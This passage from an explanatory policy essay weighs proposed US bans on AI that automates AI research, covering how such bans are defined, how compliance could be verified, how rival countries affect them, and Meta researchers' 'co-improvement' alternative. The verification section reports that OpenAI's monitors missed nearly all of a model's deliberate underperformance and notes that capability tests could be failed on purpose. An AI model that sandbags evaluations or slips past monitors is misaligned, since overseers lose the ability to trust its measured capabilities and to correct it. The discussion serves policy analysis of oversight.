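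The tuning agent is the hardest case. It improves an AI system with little human help by changing settings, starting runs and keeping whatever works. If a person chose the settings to vary and the score to maximise, the work would not be open-ended, so it would not meet OpenAI's 2023 definition of High. A rule based on that definition would allow the agent, while a ban on automating any part of AI research would stop it.

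Most supporters of a ban have in mind an agent that picks its own questions and acts on the results. All three proposals could cover such an agent, but whether Khanna's does depends on what the agent works on. One that studied a different company's model might not count as improving itself.

One model often does all three jobs. Sanders and Casar's test concerns what a system can do, so a model capable of the third job would be illegal even if a customer wanted it only for code completion. SB 27's waiting period concerns how the company uses the model, so it can treat the three jobs differently. A rule about use is easier to tailor, but the company still has a capable model that somebody could use in violation of the rule.

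The phrase "AI that improves AI" is too broad to define what a ban should cover. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort self-improvement by what the system can change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. Ordinary training already changes the weights automatically. Models also produce training data and grade answers, which Weston and Foerster call standard building blocks of frontier models. A ban on all five would end modern AI development, and a narrower ban on changing architecture and code could still cover most of the code that Anthropic's engineers now produce with Claude.

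A better rule might let agents write code and run experiments but require a person to choose each research direction. Companies could comply in name only. For example, a researcher who had to approve 200 experiments in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. Regulators would need to examine how often people rejected or changed proposals, and what information they had when they approved them.

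Graduated rules avoid some of this difficulty. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has called for stronger safeguards as AI research becomes more autonomous. A tuning agent might need logging and a compute limit, while one that ran its own research programme would need a licence. Misclassifying an agent would do less damage than it would under a rule with a single line between legal and criminal.

### Hidden failures and verification

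OpenAI's tests of Astra support the premise that conditions can fail without anyone noticing, since OpenAI's monitors missed nearly all of the model's deliberate underperformance. But somebody also has to check compliance with a ban, and the four prohibitions differ a lot in how easily outsiders could do this.

Large training runs are the easiest to check, because they keep many chips busy for weeks. Inspectors would need reliable logs of when the weights changed and which model did each job to enforce a waiting period. To enforce a ban on AI that improves AI, they would have to understand the work being done, because an experiment uses the same chips whether a person or an agent thought of it. A ban on superintelligence would depend on capability tests, which a sufficiently capable model might fail on purpose.

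The US proposals would monitor companies in different ways. Khanna would place independent auditors inside every frontier company, reporting directly to the new federal agency. AB 1 would require evaluators assigned by the state. SB 27 would require companies to report monthly on how they divide their compute and to publish employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Independent verification of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap, and Lifland and colleagues note that the regulator would have no power to audit in the meantime. Each developer could also choose how to measure its computing operations, and would naturally prefer a method that made its research share look small.

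One reply is that a ban makes violations easier to recognise. A single log entry can prove that an agent broke a ban on starting training runs, whereas a rule requiring adequate safeguards leaves an inspector to judge what is adequate. A large secret programme would also be hard to hide from the engineers who ran the chips, and some of them might report it, especially if they faced prosecution for taking part. This protection would weaken as agents took over the engineers' work, because fewer people would know what the company was doing.

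The reply is good enough for a ban on large runs or on a particular use of a known model. It is much weaker for a ban on self-improvement in general, because the company and the inspector could have the same complete log and still disagree about whether the agent or its supervisor did the research.

### Rival companies and rival countries

In a footnote to *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Akash wrote that the safest path would involve a moratorium on developing superintelligence and a single international project on AI safety. A national law would go less far, but it would bind every company in its territory. A company that would lose its lead by waiting three months alone would lose much less if its main competitors had to wait too. Casar said that letting companies set rules by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

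A US ban would leave foreign developers free to continue. Roll Call quotes President Donald Trump saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China by a lot. It also reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If a foreign developer automated AI research first, the ban might only have changed which developer took the risk.

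Trump's argument assumes a large American lead, but with that lead the United States could pause briefly without falling behind and use the time to negotiate. Sanders and Casar would direct the government to seek international agreements, and Khanna would add targeted export controls. Under a permanent ban, however, a rival that kept working would eventually catch up, so a permanent ban needs an agreement with China that both sides can check.

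Chip tracking would help with that, though a country could make progress in software without buying more chips. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy in which the US government would build technology for verifying possible agreements before it knows whether it will want such agreements. This seems sensible whatever one thinks of a ban, because without the technology, governments that decided to stop would have to either trust one another to do so or carry on.

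### Joint research instead of full automation

Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, suggested in December 2025 that developers should aim for a different kind of AI, which they call "co-improvement". Companies would train models to work with researchers at every stage, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing failures, instead of trying to remove people from AI research as quickly as possible. They would also build benchmarks and training data for these collaborative skills, as they have for coding.

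They argue that this would be both faster and safer than full automation. People and models are currently good at different things. Past breakthroughs took researchers much effort and many dead ends, so a better research partner might find the next one sooner. People who take part at each step also have more chances to notice if the work is becoming dangerous. A fully autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, such as a version of "solving AI" that ignores what people need.

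Weston and Foerster's position paper contains no experiments, and later evidence on its claim about speed is mixed. More than half of the successful day-long tasks in OpenAI's records involved human intervention, so people still seem to add something. But the agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study did no better when people gave them ideas to start from. If models continue to improve, the human partner could become the slowest part of the process, and a company in a race would have a reason to do without one. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas.

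Co-improvement would not satisfy supporters of a ban on superintelligence, because Weston and Foerster expect a successful programme to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. It is also not meant to slow research down. It could still make a ban on fully automated research easier to accept, since companies could use their models productively without breaking the ban. For that to work, regulators would have to require that people understand and direct the research, because a company could otherwise call almost any level of automation a collaboration.
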